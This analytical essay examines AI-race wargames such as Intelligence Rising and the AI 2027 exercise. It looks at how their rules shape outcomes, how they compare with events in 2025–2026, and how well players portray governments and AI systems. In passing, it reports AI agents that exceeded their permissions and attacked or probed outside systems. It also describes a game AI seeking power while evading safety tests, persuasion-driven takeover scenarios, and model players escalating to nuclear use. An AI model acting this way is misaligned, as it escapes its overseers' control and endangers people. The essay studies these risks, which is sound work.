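| States spy on AI developers | Fits in part |
| Companies and governments form national blocs | Fits |
| Government policy is late and reactive | Fits loosely |
| A new Republican president upsets earlier agreements | Mixed |
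| Companies leave safety until the very end | Conflicts |
| No team delays the final deployment for safety | Cannot be judged |
| Several teams reach RTAI at about the same time | Cannot be judged |
| Someone cheats on a treaty to slow AI | Cannot be judged |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Cannot be judged |
| Officials need attribution first in an AI cyberattack (RAND) | Fits |

The findings that cannot be judged all depend on RTAI, or on a treaty to slow its development, and neither exists. The nearest thing to a treaty is the dialogue on advanced AI that the US and Chinese governments agreed on in September 2026, along with a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue does not commit either side to slow down, so neither has a commitment to cheat on. It could begin the years of trust-building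 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend, or it could lead nowhere.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. This fits the widespread hacking in the games. But the players were mostly spying to get AI rather than using it to hack, and the case does not show that any state has stolen a leading model.

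The evidence for national blocs comes mainly from the accord that President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed in September 2026, which the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary. In the games, too, American companies worked with their government while making most decisions themselves. This pattern was easy to anticipate, since American companies were very unlikely to sign such an accord with Beijing.

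The accord also fits the finding about late policy, because it came after OpenAI had paused training over the behaviour of its own systems. Governments, however, were quicker than the players to turn to the most advanced AI. In the first turns, especially in games held before ChatGPT's release, players mostly worried about privacy, bias and disinformation, and turned to catastrophic risk later. The leaders of both countries have already put the most advanced AI on their agenda, though little more than two years, the span of a single turn, have passed since the last of these games.

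Gruetzemacher and colleagues released a preprint of their paper in October 2024. In January 2025 a Republican president replaced a Democrat and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day. This matches the games' finding about elections, but the repeal was predictable without them because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024. The same president later agreed to the dialogue with China, which the games would not have led anyone to expect.

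RAND's finding about attribution has the clearest parallel. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that about a week after the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company found that its own agents were probably responsible. The same amount of time passes in RAND's story before officials learn the truth, but that was the designers' guess and players had no part in it. OpenAI traced the attack itself, which fits the European officials' reliance on developers. The episode never forced Washington to make the players' hardest choice, between confronting China and asking for its help.

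### OpenAI's pauses and the final deployment

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 look like the strongest evidence against the games' findings. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company says it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

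A defender of Intelligence Rising can reply that pausing a product release differs from holding back the game's final deployment. A team deciding whether to deploy RTAI is deciding on the last turn whether to try to win, when a rival might be about to do the same. OpenAI gave up an autumn release but can still release the model later. Nobody thought that GPT-6.1 Astra would settle the future of the world, and if a competitor's next model took some of OpenAI's customers, OpenAI could still compete. The pauses are more like those that players in some games agreed to before anyone had AGI.

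This is a good defence of the claim that no team ever delayed at the end, but it also means nobody can test that claim until a company has RTAI, which would be too late to help anyone prepare. The defence also assumes that companies will behave differently when more is at stake, and the games are the only evidence its defenders offer for that.

The defence is weaker for the finding that companies leave safety until the very end. OpenAI gave up training time and a release while it was still competing hard, long before anything like RTAI. It may have been responding more to embarrassing incidents and public pressure than to safety itself, but the players also faced incidents and angry governments, and the facilitators still saw companies cut corners. One company's choices over two months cannot overturn a pattern from 43 games, but unlike the games, they are evidence about a real company.

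OpenAI stopped because an AI system exceeded its instructions, but none of the 25 trends is about this happening before the final turn. In Intelligence Rising, the danger of an unsafe system comes mainly from a dice roll at the end. RAND's rogue-agent scenario was closer to what happened at OpenAI, although it involved a worldwide attack and OpenAI's problems were much smaller.

### How much a match is worth

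Some of the 25 trends were almost certain to match events in two such eventful years. Many of the trends are also vague. It is hard to think of anything a government could have done by 2026 that would clearly contradict the finding that policy comes late. A voluntary accord fits it, and so would a law passed after an accident. Even the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, might fit, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that proactive policies are often not proactive enough.

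The matches with later events are less impressive because most informed observers in 2024 would probably have predicted state hacking, rivalry between American and Chinese companies, and slow regulation without playing the games. The less obvious findings, such as the runner-up's attack or the refusal to wait at the end, have no real events to compare them with.

The usual teams in the games included Alphabet or Microsoft, but not the newer companies that led much of the progress in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that start-ups entered their games only as outside shocks. They treated OpenAI, which has been central to most of the events above, mainly as a reason to include Microsoft, which had invested in it.

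RAND's findings are harder to check against later events, because the researchers wanted lists of things to prepare and did not claim that the crises would happen. A government could follow their main recommendation by improving its ability to trace AI agents, which would also help in many crises that RAND did not imagine.

A fairer comparison of Intelligence Rising with later events would use claims specific enough to be proved wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra allows one small test. If OpenAI releases the model without fixing the fault its tests found because a competitor has moved ahead, it will be acting as companies did in the games. Waiting to fix the fault while competitors release stronger models would count against the pattern.

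## How the rules on AI progress shape the results

The designers of an AI game decide in advance which breakthroughs are possible, what speeds them up and how dangerous the last one will be. Players can only choose how to respond. Some of the patterns that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw may therefore come from a few assumptions about AI, each written into a particular rule.

### A chart with a known end

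To build a technology tree, designers have to assume that they know which advances lie between a language model and RTAI, and that none of them is a dead end. A team can fail a roll and try again next turn, but it can't discover that a step is impossible, or that a new method makes it unnecessary. Every game heads towards RTAI, and only bad luck, sabotage or a treaty can keep the players from getting there.

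The online version reduced the tree to two lanes of four levels. CSER says the makers simplified technology development to keep the game focused on its main objectives and make sessions easier to evaluate. A four-hour game needs some simplification. But four levels also fit into the four to six turns given in the game's slides, so a team that keeps succeeding reaches RTAI in time for a dramatic ending. With eight levels, most games would probably end without RTAI, and players would spend the session on propaganda, surveillance and jobs.

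The two lanes separate language from learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning), so a team with a few points of talent has to choose between them. A real laboratory doesn't have to choose in the same way, because companies now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning.

Another rule concerns companies that nobody plays. In the online game in which the treaty collapsed, the US players expected their agreement to halt AI progress. At the end of the turn they learned that companies outside the game, such as OpenAI and Sony, would continue to advance AI. Tencent and Alphabet then used actions to try to persuade those companies to stop. The person playing Alphabet later said he broke the treaty partly because he feared them. He thought that if somebody was going to build transformative AI, it should be his team, which had done the most safety research. The assumption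 that outside companies will continue when the players stop is reasonable, but in this game it gave one player a motive to race.

### Illustration: one researcher against six

Avin and colleagues tied research dice to talent because they wanted to explore competition for a scarce resource. The rule assumes that more researchers bring more progress, and the designer chooses how much more.

If a team advances one level whenever any of its dice shows a six, it has a 17% chance of advancing each turn with one die and a 67% chance with six. Advancing is easier in the real game, because *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* counts a 5 as a success too. The table shows how these choices affect a whole game, assuming that the team always has the same number of dice and gains at most one level a turn.

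| Rule | Chance of advancing in one turn | Chance of reaching RTAI within six turns |
|---|---|---|
| One die, needs a 6 | 17% | Under 1% |
| Six dice, needs a 6 | 67% | 68% |
| Six dice, needs a 5 or a 6 | 91% | 99% |
| Six dice, needs a 6, five levels instead of four | 67% | 35% |

Counting fives makes RTAI almost certain within twelve years, while adding one more level to the original rule makes it unlikely. Nobody has evidence about real AI that would single out one of these versions of the rule. A player who leaves thinking that RTAI will probably arrive within about a decade may have gotten that idea from the designer's choice of rule.

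The results also depend on which input to AI progress the rules track. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game around talent because in 2019 they could see leading researchers gathering at DeepMind, which made other researchers want to join them. They now regard computing power as the dominant factor in who leads, but the teams have no score for chips. A team that wants to slow a rival will therefore naturally think of poaching its staff. If dice came from chips instead of talent, export controls would be the obvious way to slow a rival, and poaching would matter less.

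### Two policy actions in two years

Each team gets two policy actions a turn, and research can advance every turn without using either. When a turn covers two years, a government gets one policy action a year, or twelve over six turns, for treaties, elections, propaganda, cyber defence and the regulation of companies. A real government can negotiate a treaty and write a safety standard in the same month. The limit therefore makes it very likely that policy will trail research.

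Gruetzemacher and colleagues use history to justify the companies' head start. By their account, it took roughly a century of car regulation before death rates from accidents began to bottom out, and social media went unregulated for over a decade. These are good reasons for the rule, but because the rule builds in the delay, late policy in the game is not further evidence that real policy will come late.

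### Illustration: one deployer against three

Suppose that each team's RTAI has an 80% chance of being safe, and that any unsafe system ruins the outcome for everyone. If one team deploys, the chance of a good ending is 80%. If three deploy, it falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Each team's system would need about a 93% chance of being safe to bring the chance of a good ending back to 80%.

Once several teams deploy, the finding that races end badly follows from arithmetic. Players influence how many teams deploy and how much safety research each has done, but a short technology tree and generous dice odds also make it more likely that several teams will deploy in the last turn.

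The truth may lie between separate rolls and a single roll for the whole world. If there were a 50% chance that the three systems were all sound or all flawed together, and a 50% chance that they were independent, three deployers would have a 66% chance of a good ending. That is still lower than the chance with one deployer, but it makes the case against a race much weaker.

The timing of the roll carries an assumption of its own, which is that nobody finds out whether a system is safe until it is too late to matter. In the online game with the failed treaty, the Chinese team won through cyber power and, with no serious rival left, chose to spend years validating its system before deploying it fully. The facilitator still rolled a ten-sided die, and the system turned out to be safe. (The facilitators' observation that no team ever delayed deployment presumably concerns teams that still had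 rivals.)

Real developers get earlier warnings, as OpenAI did in 2026. A designer could model this by giving every third-level system a 10% chance each turn of a visible failure that everyone survives. If two teams each had such a system for two turns, players would see at least one warning in about a third of games. They might then work on safety earlier, or they might ignore the warnings, which would be a more interesting result than the present game can produce.

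### The preset pace of the AI 2027 exercise

The organisers of the AI 2027 exercise fix the pace of AI progress in advance. They assume that, at least over a few months, progress doesn't depend much on which company has the best staff or the most money. Progress can't turn out slower than forecast during the game, so any lesson about how little time governments would have comes from the organisers' forecast.

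One player has written about the two variants in which one government is unusually worried and competent. The humans won easily when that government was American, but the AIs won easily when it was Chinese. The player concluded that China has much less leverage to push for a pause, because the United States has more computing power and more influence abroad.

The comparison is useful because the organisers mainly changed who was worried. But the Chinese variant began only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though he agreed that its situation was rough. Neither variant allowed a slower strategy, such as spending two years building support among trading partners. The conclusion about China therefore depends on the starting date as well as the balance of power, and it comes from one game of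 each kind.

### Sorting the patterns

Gruetzemacher and colleagues pair the patterns that recurred in their game with the rules that may have contributed to them, which is unusually candid for designers writing about their own game. From these pairings and the rules on the slides, we can roughly sort the patterns by how much of each the designers wrote into the game.

| Pattern | Rule that contributes to it | Source of the pattern |
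|---|---|---|
| Elections disrupt American policy | An election falls every second turn, and the US team may have to play a new administration | Largely written in |
| Nationalisation is harder in the United States than in China | Facilitators may require extra checks of the US team | Largely written in |
| Governments react late | Companies start ahead, and research costs no policy actions | Largely written in |
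| Races end badly | Each team rolls for safety, and one failure ruins everyone | Largely written in |
| Teams steal research | A single secret action and a good roll can be enough | Partly written in |
| Companies poach staff | Talent supplies the research dice | Partly written in |
| Signatories cheat on treaties | The facilitator may explain how easy cheating is and ask each team in secret | Partly written in |
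| The runner-up attacks the leader | One team can win alone, but the teams can't win together | Partly written in |
| The Chinese government and its company plan together | None that tells them to | Apparently free |
| American companies go behind their government's back | None that tells them to | Apparently free |
| China invades Taiwan for its chip factories | None, since the game has no score for chips | Apparently free |

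The nationalisation result shows how a rule can directly produce a pattern. If the US team must pass a check in Congress and then one in court, with a 60% chance at each, it succeeds 36% of the time. If the Chinese team faces no checks, it always succeeds. American players would soon learn to prefer a partnership. The designers have sensible reasons for the difference, but readers shouldn't treat the number of American partnerships as a finding about American politics.

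The rules fix when elections happen but leave open some of what follows. The calendar guarantees regular disruption. No rule on the slides makes a new Republican administration abandon agreements that other countries relied on. Players and facilitators added that themselves, probably from what they had read in the news.

In the middle group, the rules make a move attractive, but players still have to choose it. Someone who steals research has decided that the reward is worth the risk of getting caught. The defection check probably increases cheating, because it prompts players to consider breaking a treaty they might otherwise have kept out of inattention. Leaving the check out would also build in an assumption, because treaties would then hold by default.

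The results most likely to be real findings are those that no rule explains. For example, the Chinese government and its company planned together unprompted, while American companies more often acted independently.

The rules may partly explain even this difference. A player running Tencent who knows that Beijing can take over the company without a fight has a good reason to stay close to Beijing. The game also has only four teams, two from each country, so national blocs are one of only three ways to divide them into pairs. Players also arrive with ideas about how Chinese companies behave, which may produce a pattern even where the rules don't.

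The invasions of Taiwan came from both the players and the facilitator's decisions. Players thought of invading themselves, and the rules did not let them win any chips by it. But the facilitator had to decide how badly an invasion would hurt American companies, and later players of the Chinese government could have heard how well earlier invasions had worked.

### A pace faster than the designers expected

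The pace of AI progress is the most important assumption in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they set it faster than their median estimate, the pace they thought AI was as likely to exceed as to fall short of. They say the faster pace has since proved more accurate.

Growth in AI capabilities has so far favoured designers who assumed fast progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A game designed in 2019 around a cautious estimate would now look dated.

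But nobody has built RTAI, so nobody can check the last and most important level. A game that started in 2020 and ran for ten to fourteen imagined years would end between 2030 and 2034. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system, which would make the game's pace about right. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and on the condition that it arrives before 2100. By that forecast, the game is more than fifteen years too fast, although the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

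The game also lets teams earn money from AI quickly, since even a text-completion product raises a team's budget. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings had stayed at 37%. The designers may have been right about how fast AI would improve but overestimated how fast it would change the economy, and RTAI is defined by economic change.

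Even if a game got the pace of AI progress exactly right, its other rules could still be wrong, such as a rule that three systems fail independently or that a government can do only one thing a year.

### When Red was told to win

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game that illustrates how one rule might reverse an outcome. There are no human players, and AI models make the decisions for both sides in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

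In the first version, the AI players set their own agendas. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

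League and Dawson had expected escalation from the start because of earlier work by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. They say he found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulated crises, whereas Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. On either figure, his AI players were far more aggressive than theirs in the first two versions.

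League and Dawson suggest, cautiously because they ran each version only a few times, that the escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players chose their own goals, and they could describe any move instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about AI models and not about human behaviour. According to League and Dawson, Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to training text that is full of coercion and deterrence theory.

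Payne's experiment with AI models can't show how people would behave in an AI race, but it gives a reason to check. The opening slides of Intelligence Rising give every team an explicit objective under the heading "How do I win?", while RAND's games and the AI 2027 exercise have no such list of objectives. Intelligence Rising also has a final turn, and Live Science reports that one of Payne's models, GPT-5.2, was passive until it faced a deadline and then became ruthless.

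One human player also described the effect that League and Dawson suspect, though a single account is weak evidence. He was one of the US players in the online game with the failed treaty, and he realised during play that he should prefer a rival's victory to everyone losing. He thought he shouldn't act on this, for the sake of a fun, competitive game. He also wrote that he cooperated early on because he liked to, as nothing in the game rewarded it.

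### The use of a stated assumption

A designer can reply that all of this is a strength, because people can dispute a written rule more easily than a facilitator's unstated belief. Avin and colleagues also found that the structured game offered a better chance of detecting patterns than the free-form one. Designers can then use a game to answer a conditional question, such as what governments would do if RTAI were ten years away, without anyone having to believe that it is. Climate scientists similarly ask what would happen under a given path of emissions.

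People can learn from a game without accepting its forecast's dates if it produces something beyond its assumptions. In the Chinese variant of the AI 2027 exercise, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most new chips, suddenly became more important. If, for illustration, Taiwan makes 4 units of computing power a month and the world has 100, a month's output adds 4%. After strikes destroy 80 units, the same output adds 20%. This effect occurs whenever an attack destroys existing computing power but spares the chip factories.

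The reply is weaker for results such as "races end badly", which a reader could calculate from the safety roll. It also fails when people present a result to an audience without its conditions. It is useful to say that more developers mean more danger if each developer's system fails independently and any failure is fatal. The claim "Our games show that races end in catastrophe" omits those conditions.

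### Changing one rule at a time

Designers could measure a rule's effect by running the game again with only that rule changed. They can't do this from the 43 games of Intelligence Rising alone, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues made no significant changes to the core rules over the period. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one AI model to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the result more precise but still wrong. Playing many games under one set of rules has the same problem.

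A designer could estimate the effect of the rules without players by writing a short program in which teams choose their moves at random. Running it thousands of times would show how often RTAI arrives, how often several teams reach it together, and how often the game ends badly for the world. If real games produce similar figures, the rules account for most of the result, and only the difference would need to be explained by how people behave.

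Existing records might also help. The three facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games (some games had more than one facilitator), and they handled nationalisation and safety slightly differently. Comparing how often American takeovers succeeded under each facilitator would take little work, though the facilitators filled in forms for only 17 games. Games that use the newer policy tree could also be compared with those that used the old rules. If governments still act late in the newer games, the pattern depends less on the old rules than it seems.

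League and Dawson propose a good design for a proper experiment. They want to use a single AI model and a single scenario, and to vary separately whether the game sets the players' goals and whether players pick moves from a menu. They expect this to take a few hundred runs, which is easy with AI players but not feasible with people.

Researchers who run these games with human players can detect only large effects of a rule change. If the runner-up attacked the leader in 90% of games under one rule and 40% under another, about 17 games under each rule would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the figures were 60% and 30%, it would take 40 to 50 games under each.

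The victory conditions are probably the best rule to change first. Half the groups could play with the present slides, and the other half with an added rule that every team wins if teams jointly build a safe RTAI. The dice, the pace of progress and everything else would stay the same. If the runner-up still attacked as often, fear of a rival's RTAI would be a much better explanation for the attacks than it is now. If the attacks mostly stopped, officials who had heard about them would need to know that the victory conditions had caused most of them.

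## How well players represent foreign governments, rival labs and AI systems

The rules determine how fast AI improves, but the players decide what the Chinese government wants, how much risk a lab's chief executive will accept and what goals a powerful AI system has. Role fidelity is how closely those decisions match the ones the real actor would make. So far, the evidence on role fidelity in AI games is mostly observations by facilitators and players, some of which are discouraging.

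### Mirror-imaging, stereotype and ignorance

Intelligence analysts can misjudge a foreign government through mirror-imaging, which means filling gaps in their own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. Richards Heuer defines the term this way in the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book based on articles he wrote for CIA colleagues from 1978 to 1986. He counts it among the especially dangerous biases in the closing checklist, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*.

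In 1977, American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many people in the agencies, especially those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed it because they couldn't see which enemy the country would use such a weapon on. India's nuclear tests in 1998 surprised analysts who had assumed that fear of American sanctions would hold India's new government back. Heuer argues that the American view of another country's interests is usually irrelevant, since that country acts on its own view.

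Heuer treats any thought that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" as mirror-imaging, which means assuming that others think as we do, yet a facilitator asks role-players to think almost exactly that. He still recommends role-play because he thinks that acting out a part in a group breaks analysts out of their usual way of thinking, while imagining a foreign leader's reaction at one's desk does not. But his players were analysts, and he advised starting from the current situation because they already knew it and had nothing to learn first. A student who plays the Chinese president in an imagined 2030 gets the same freedom from habit but lacks the analysts' knowledge.

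Ignorance of a role is a simpler problem, since players usually know when they don't understand the role. In early games of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of what a technology company's chief executive or head of AI research cares about. Some players, given a long list of research projects, picked at random or took the first that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues attribute this to the number of options, though unfamiliarity with the job probably contributed.

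Players who don't know how a character thinks may substitute their own reasoning, which is called mirror-imaging, and feel well informed. They may also rely on a stereotype of the character's group. Both habits hide how little the players know about the character. Mirror-imaging usually makes a foreign leader seem too familiar, while stereotyping tends to make the leader seem too strange.

### Illustration: an American offer to freeze AI development

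Suppose a Western player plays China's president. An American company is about a year from RTAI, Tencent is well behind, and the US team proposes that both countries freeze AI development and let inspectors in.

A player who mirror-images asks what they themselves would do. Playing China, someone who came worried about AI safety would be relieved and sign an agreement, while a former Pentagon official might see a second Sputnik and order a crash programme. Both would say they had thought hard about China's position, but their answers would differ only because of differences between the two players.

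A player who relies on the stereotype of Chinese leaders as ruthless, patient autocrats signs an agreement in bad faith, orders the theft of the American model and prepares to blockade Taiwan.

A third player starts from what the Chinese government has published. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" programme of 2025 is largely about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. A freeze at present levels would make the American lead permanent, so this player's president would probably refuse it. The president might instead offer a pause in return for an end to American restrictions on chip exports, while Chinese firms kept putting existing AI to work.

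That answer could still be wrong, because the Chinese government writes such documents partly for foreign readers and none of these covers a rival on the verge of RTAI. But the other players can look up the documents and dispute the inference, which they can't do when a player relies on a feeling about what he or she would do as president.

### What facilitators and players noticed

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many of their players, who were mostly American or European, were much more comfortable in Western roles than as China or a Chinese company. They add that it isn't clear whether confident players were more accurate. When an election in the game changed the party in power, even American citizens were bad at switching quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. If Americans struggle to play an American politician from the other party, a European player's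 confidence as Xi Jinping is little reason to think the portrayal is accurate.

Portrayals of Republican presidents varied a good deal between games. The facilitators think this reflects uncertainty about how a real Republican president would act, but it may also reflect how little some players knew about Republicans. Someone who played the current president as a stereotypical Republican would probably have predicted that he would revoke his predecessor's AI order, but not that he would agree to a dialogue with Beijing.

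Players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, and those from policy or business on institutions or markets. An engineer and a lawyer may therefore play China's president differently because of their professions rather than anything to do with China.

How accurately players represent governments matters most for the finding that China was at least as careful about safety as the United States. In many of the games that China won, players had reduced the risk from the AI itself as far as possible. Players may have understood something true about Chinese policy, but they may also have projected their own concerns onto China, since many were already worried about AI safety before the game. However, people from the same pool played the companies as more irresponsible than either government, so the players' own values can't be the whole explanation. A government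 team's position in the game probably encouraged caution.

China was less gentle in the online game in which the treaty collapsed. Its player had asked for the role because he expected to outmanoeuvre kind, safety-minded opponents. He thought his mixture of fine words and hidden preparation roughly resembled how Chinese officials act abroad. He also suspected that his China cared too much about its influence overseas, because real Chinese politicians worry more about keeping their positions at home. A team of two or three people has no domestic rivals unless the facilitator invents some. One of his American opponents wrote that he kept switching between modelling how a real administration would behave and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government.

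Players frequently objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this objection could reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination, citing the East India Company as a precedent for such dominance. A player who finds the idea silly won't take the risks that a chief executive who believes it is possible will take. Four of the 43 games were for groups from AI companies. Comparing how those groups and students played the company teams, as far as the records allow, would be an easy first check.

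### A China with the organisers' worries

The "Optimal China" variant of the AI 2027 exercise got around the problem by specifying that China's leadership was competent, worried, and unwilling to accept either a catastrophe caused by AI or American dominance of AI. The other players were to behave as they expected the real actors would. According to one player's account, China couldn't win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States, and had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk of an AI takeover.

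The game explores what a Chinese government that shared the organisers' worries could achieve, so it can't show what the actual leadership would do. This mirror-imaging is deliberate and does no harm as long as everyone remembers it. The result still depends on how accurately the supporting roles are played. Someone decided that Brazil would be too frightened to back Beijing, for example, and a Brazilian diplomat might have decided otherwise.

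### Same facts, different role

Even a player who knows a country well may read the facts differently once they have a side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a case in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a traffic accident. Two people, one on each side, get the same information and know that it is the same. Reviewing this line of research, Spamann (2024) reports that after only half an hour of preparation, students tended to overestimate the strength of their randomly assigned side, and that negotiations broke down as a result.

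A small disagreement about the facts can be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose the motorcyclist's side expects a judge to award $60,000, the driver's side expects $40,000, and a trial would cost each of them $5,000. The motorcyclist expects to keep $55,000 after a trial and won't accept less. The driver expects to lose $45,000 in all and won't pay more. If both had expected an award of $50,000, they would have accepted any settlement between $45,000 and $55,000.

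Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, argue that the bias arises because people evaluate the information selectively, and they report evidence of the bias in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the accident experiment in a computer laboratory with largely the same results. Practising lawyers' predictions also lean towards their own side, though Spamann notes that lawyers have some choice over which side they work for. The experiments avoid that objection by assigning sides at random.

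A role can change people's estimates even when they have no opponent. Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961) studied estimates of costs and sales in *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*. According to Avin and colleagues' summary, people with the same data produced significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had been told to play. The experimenters hypothesised that people estimate as if an error in one direction would hurt them more. For example, someone responsible for a budget might rather guess too high than too low.

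Some of this bias probably makes players more realistic, since real officials favour their own side too. A player who starts to read ambiguous intelligence in China's favour is behaving a little more like a Chinese official. But two American students playing Washington and Beijing might fail to agree on inspections because of the same bias that keeps students from settling a motorcycle case. A collapsed treaty is therefore weak evidence that the players have reproduced anything specific to the two governments.

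### Playing an AI system

Nobody knows what a very capable AI system would want, so there is no real actor to compare the player with. We can only assume certain goals and ask whether a system with those goals would act as the player did.

The dice roll in the AI 2027 exercise keeps the player from choosing a favourite story and lets different sessions explore different kinds of AI, but the designer sets the odds. If two faces of a six-sided die stand for goals that conflict with human intentions, about ten games in thirty will feature an AI with such goals, and if four faces do, about twenty will. The proportion of games that end in an AI takeover would depend largely on the designer's choice.

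The draw also leaves much of the character to the player. In the "Optimal China" game, the AI sought power within some ethical limits. One of its goals was to follow its developer's written specification, and the players used the one OpenAI has published. The AI put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American laboratory, it mattered who was physically at the computers writing that prompt. The laboratories' safety tests missed the AI's power-seeking because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Tests could plausibly fail this way, and the players came across the problem because the AI was more complicated than a villain.

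A player who has to improvise an AI system's goals will often fall back on films, or on human motives such as fear of death and resentment of orders. The result is either a stereotype or a mirror image of the player, and nobody in the game has the experience to correct it.

Adler's remark that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could applies to persuasion too. The player who described the "Optimal China" game concluded that an AI can effectively take over through persuasion quite early, and that beyond a certain level of ability every important character needs AI advisers. The human playing the AI is only as persuasive as a human, so the other players have to agree that its advice works. The player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the one in the game.

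The number of AIs is also hard to represent. A reader of that account objected that a handful is far too few, because the future will probably contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. One of the people involved replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In their game, the five largest groups of AIs controlled something like 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. One company's AIs began as a fifth of the total and at one point passed half. A few characters can stand for the whole population if this concentration lasts, but that forecast about the industry might be wrong.

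A language model could play the AI system instead. It could run many agents at once, and designers could easily replay a turn with different instructions. But a model playing a future superintelligence is also acting, and it may draw on the many stories about AI in its training text. The objective in its instructions may also determine how it behaves, as League and Dawson suspected after their border crisis. Its moves are better evidence about that model than about its successors. For an afternoon's training, the random draw seems the best choice, because everyone can see that the goals are an assumption. A research team could give a person and a language model the same goals and compare their moves.

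### Remedies and their limits

People can keep a false idea of a rival despite evidence against it. Heuer describes Abraham Ben-Zvi's analysis of five attacks that intelligence services failed to foresee. Whenever reports of enemy preparations contradicted the analysts' assumptions about what the enemy wanted, the analysts relied on their assumptions. An official who leaves a game with a vivid but mistaken idea of China might discount later warnings in the same way.

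Written role briefs, such as the character sheets in Intelligence Rising, are the easiest remedy. They work well when players simply lack information, for example about what a head of AI research controls. They help less with mirror-imaging, because every player then works from one designer's idea of China. A brief could reduce this danger by citing real decisions, including one or two that surprised Western observers. Facilitators could also hand out the scenario description before telling players their teams, since people seem to interpret facts differently once they know their side. Babcock and Loewenstein report that correcting bargainers' biases can make deadlock less common, but a player trained to be even-handed may represent a real negotiator less accurately.

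Specialist players should help. In the South African case, the people who knew least about the country were the quickest to dismiss the evidence. But specialists share assumptions. Heuer describes a CIA office where three analysts from other branches, with no special knowledge of the subject, reviewed each report, and he says they were better at spotting hidden assumptions. A game could similarly have a China specialist play China's president and let an outsider question each move. People who know both Chinese politics and advanced AI are probably scarce, so few games will get one.

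Teams from the country being represented would know things that no brief contains and that the Americans who played the Soviet side in Cold War games could not have known. But a Chinese graduate student in London is far removed from Politburo decision-making, and the trouble Americans have representing a president from the other party suggests that citizenship isn't enough. Serving officials may also keep to the official line in front of foreigners.

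Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like others to run games elsewhere in the world and compare the lessons. A useful comparison would give Chinese and Western participants the same China role and the same American offer to freeze AI development. In a short decision game, each person's answer would be a separate data point, so a few dozen people in each group would probably be enough to detect a large difference. Both groups should also play the American president, to check whether one group favors treaties more regardless of role.

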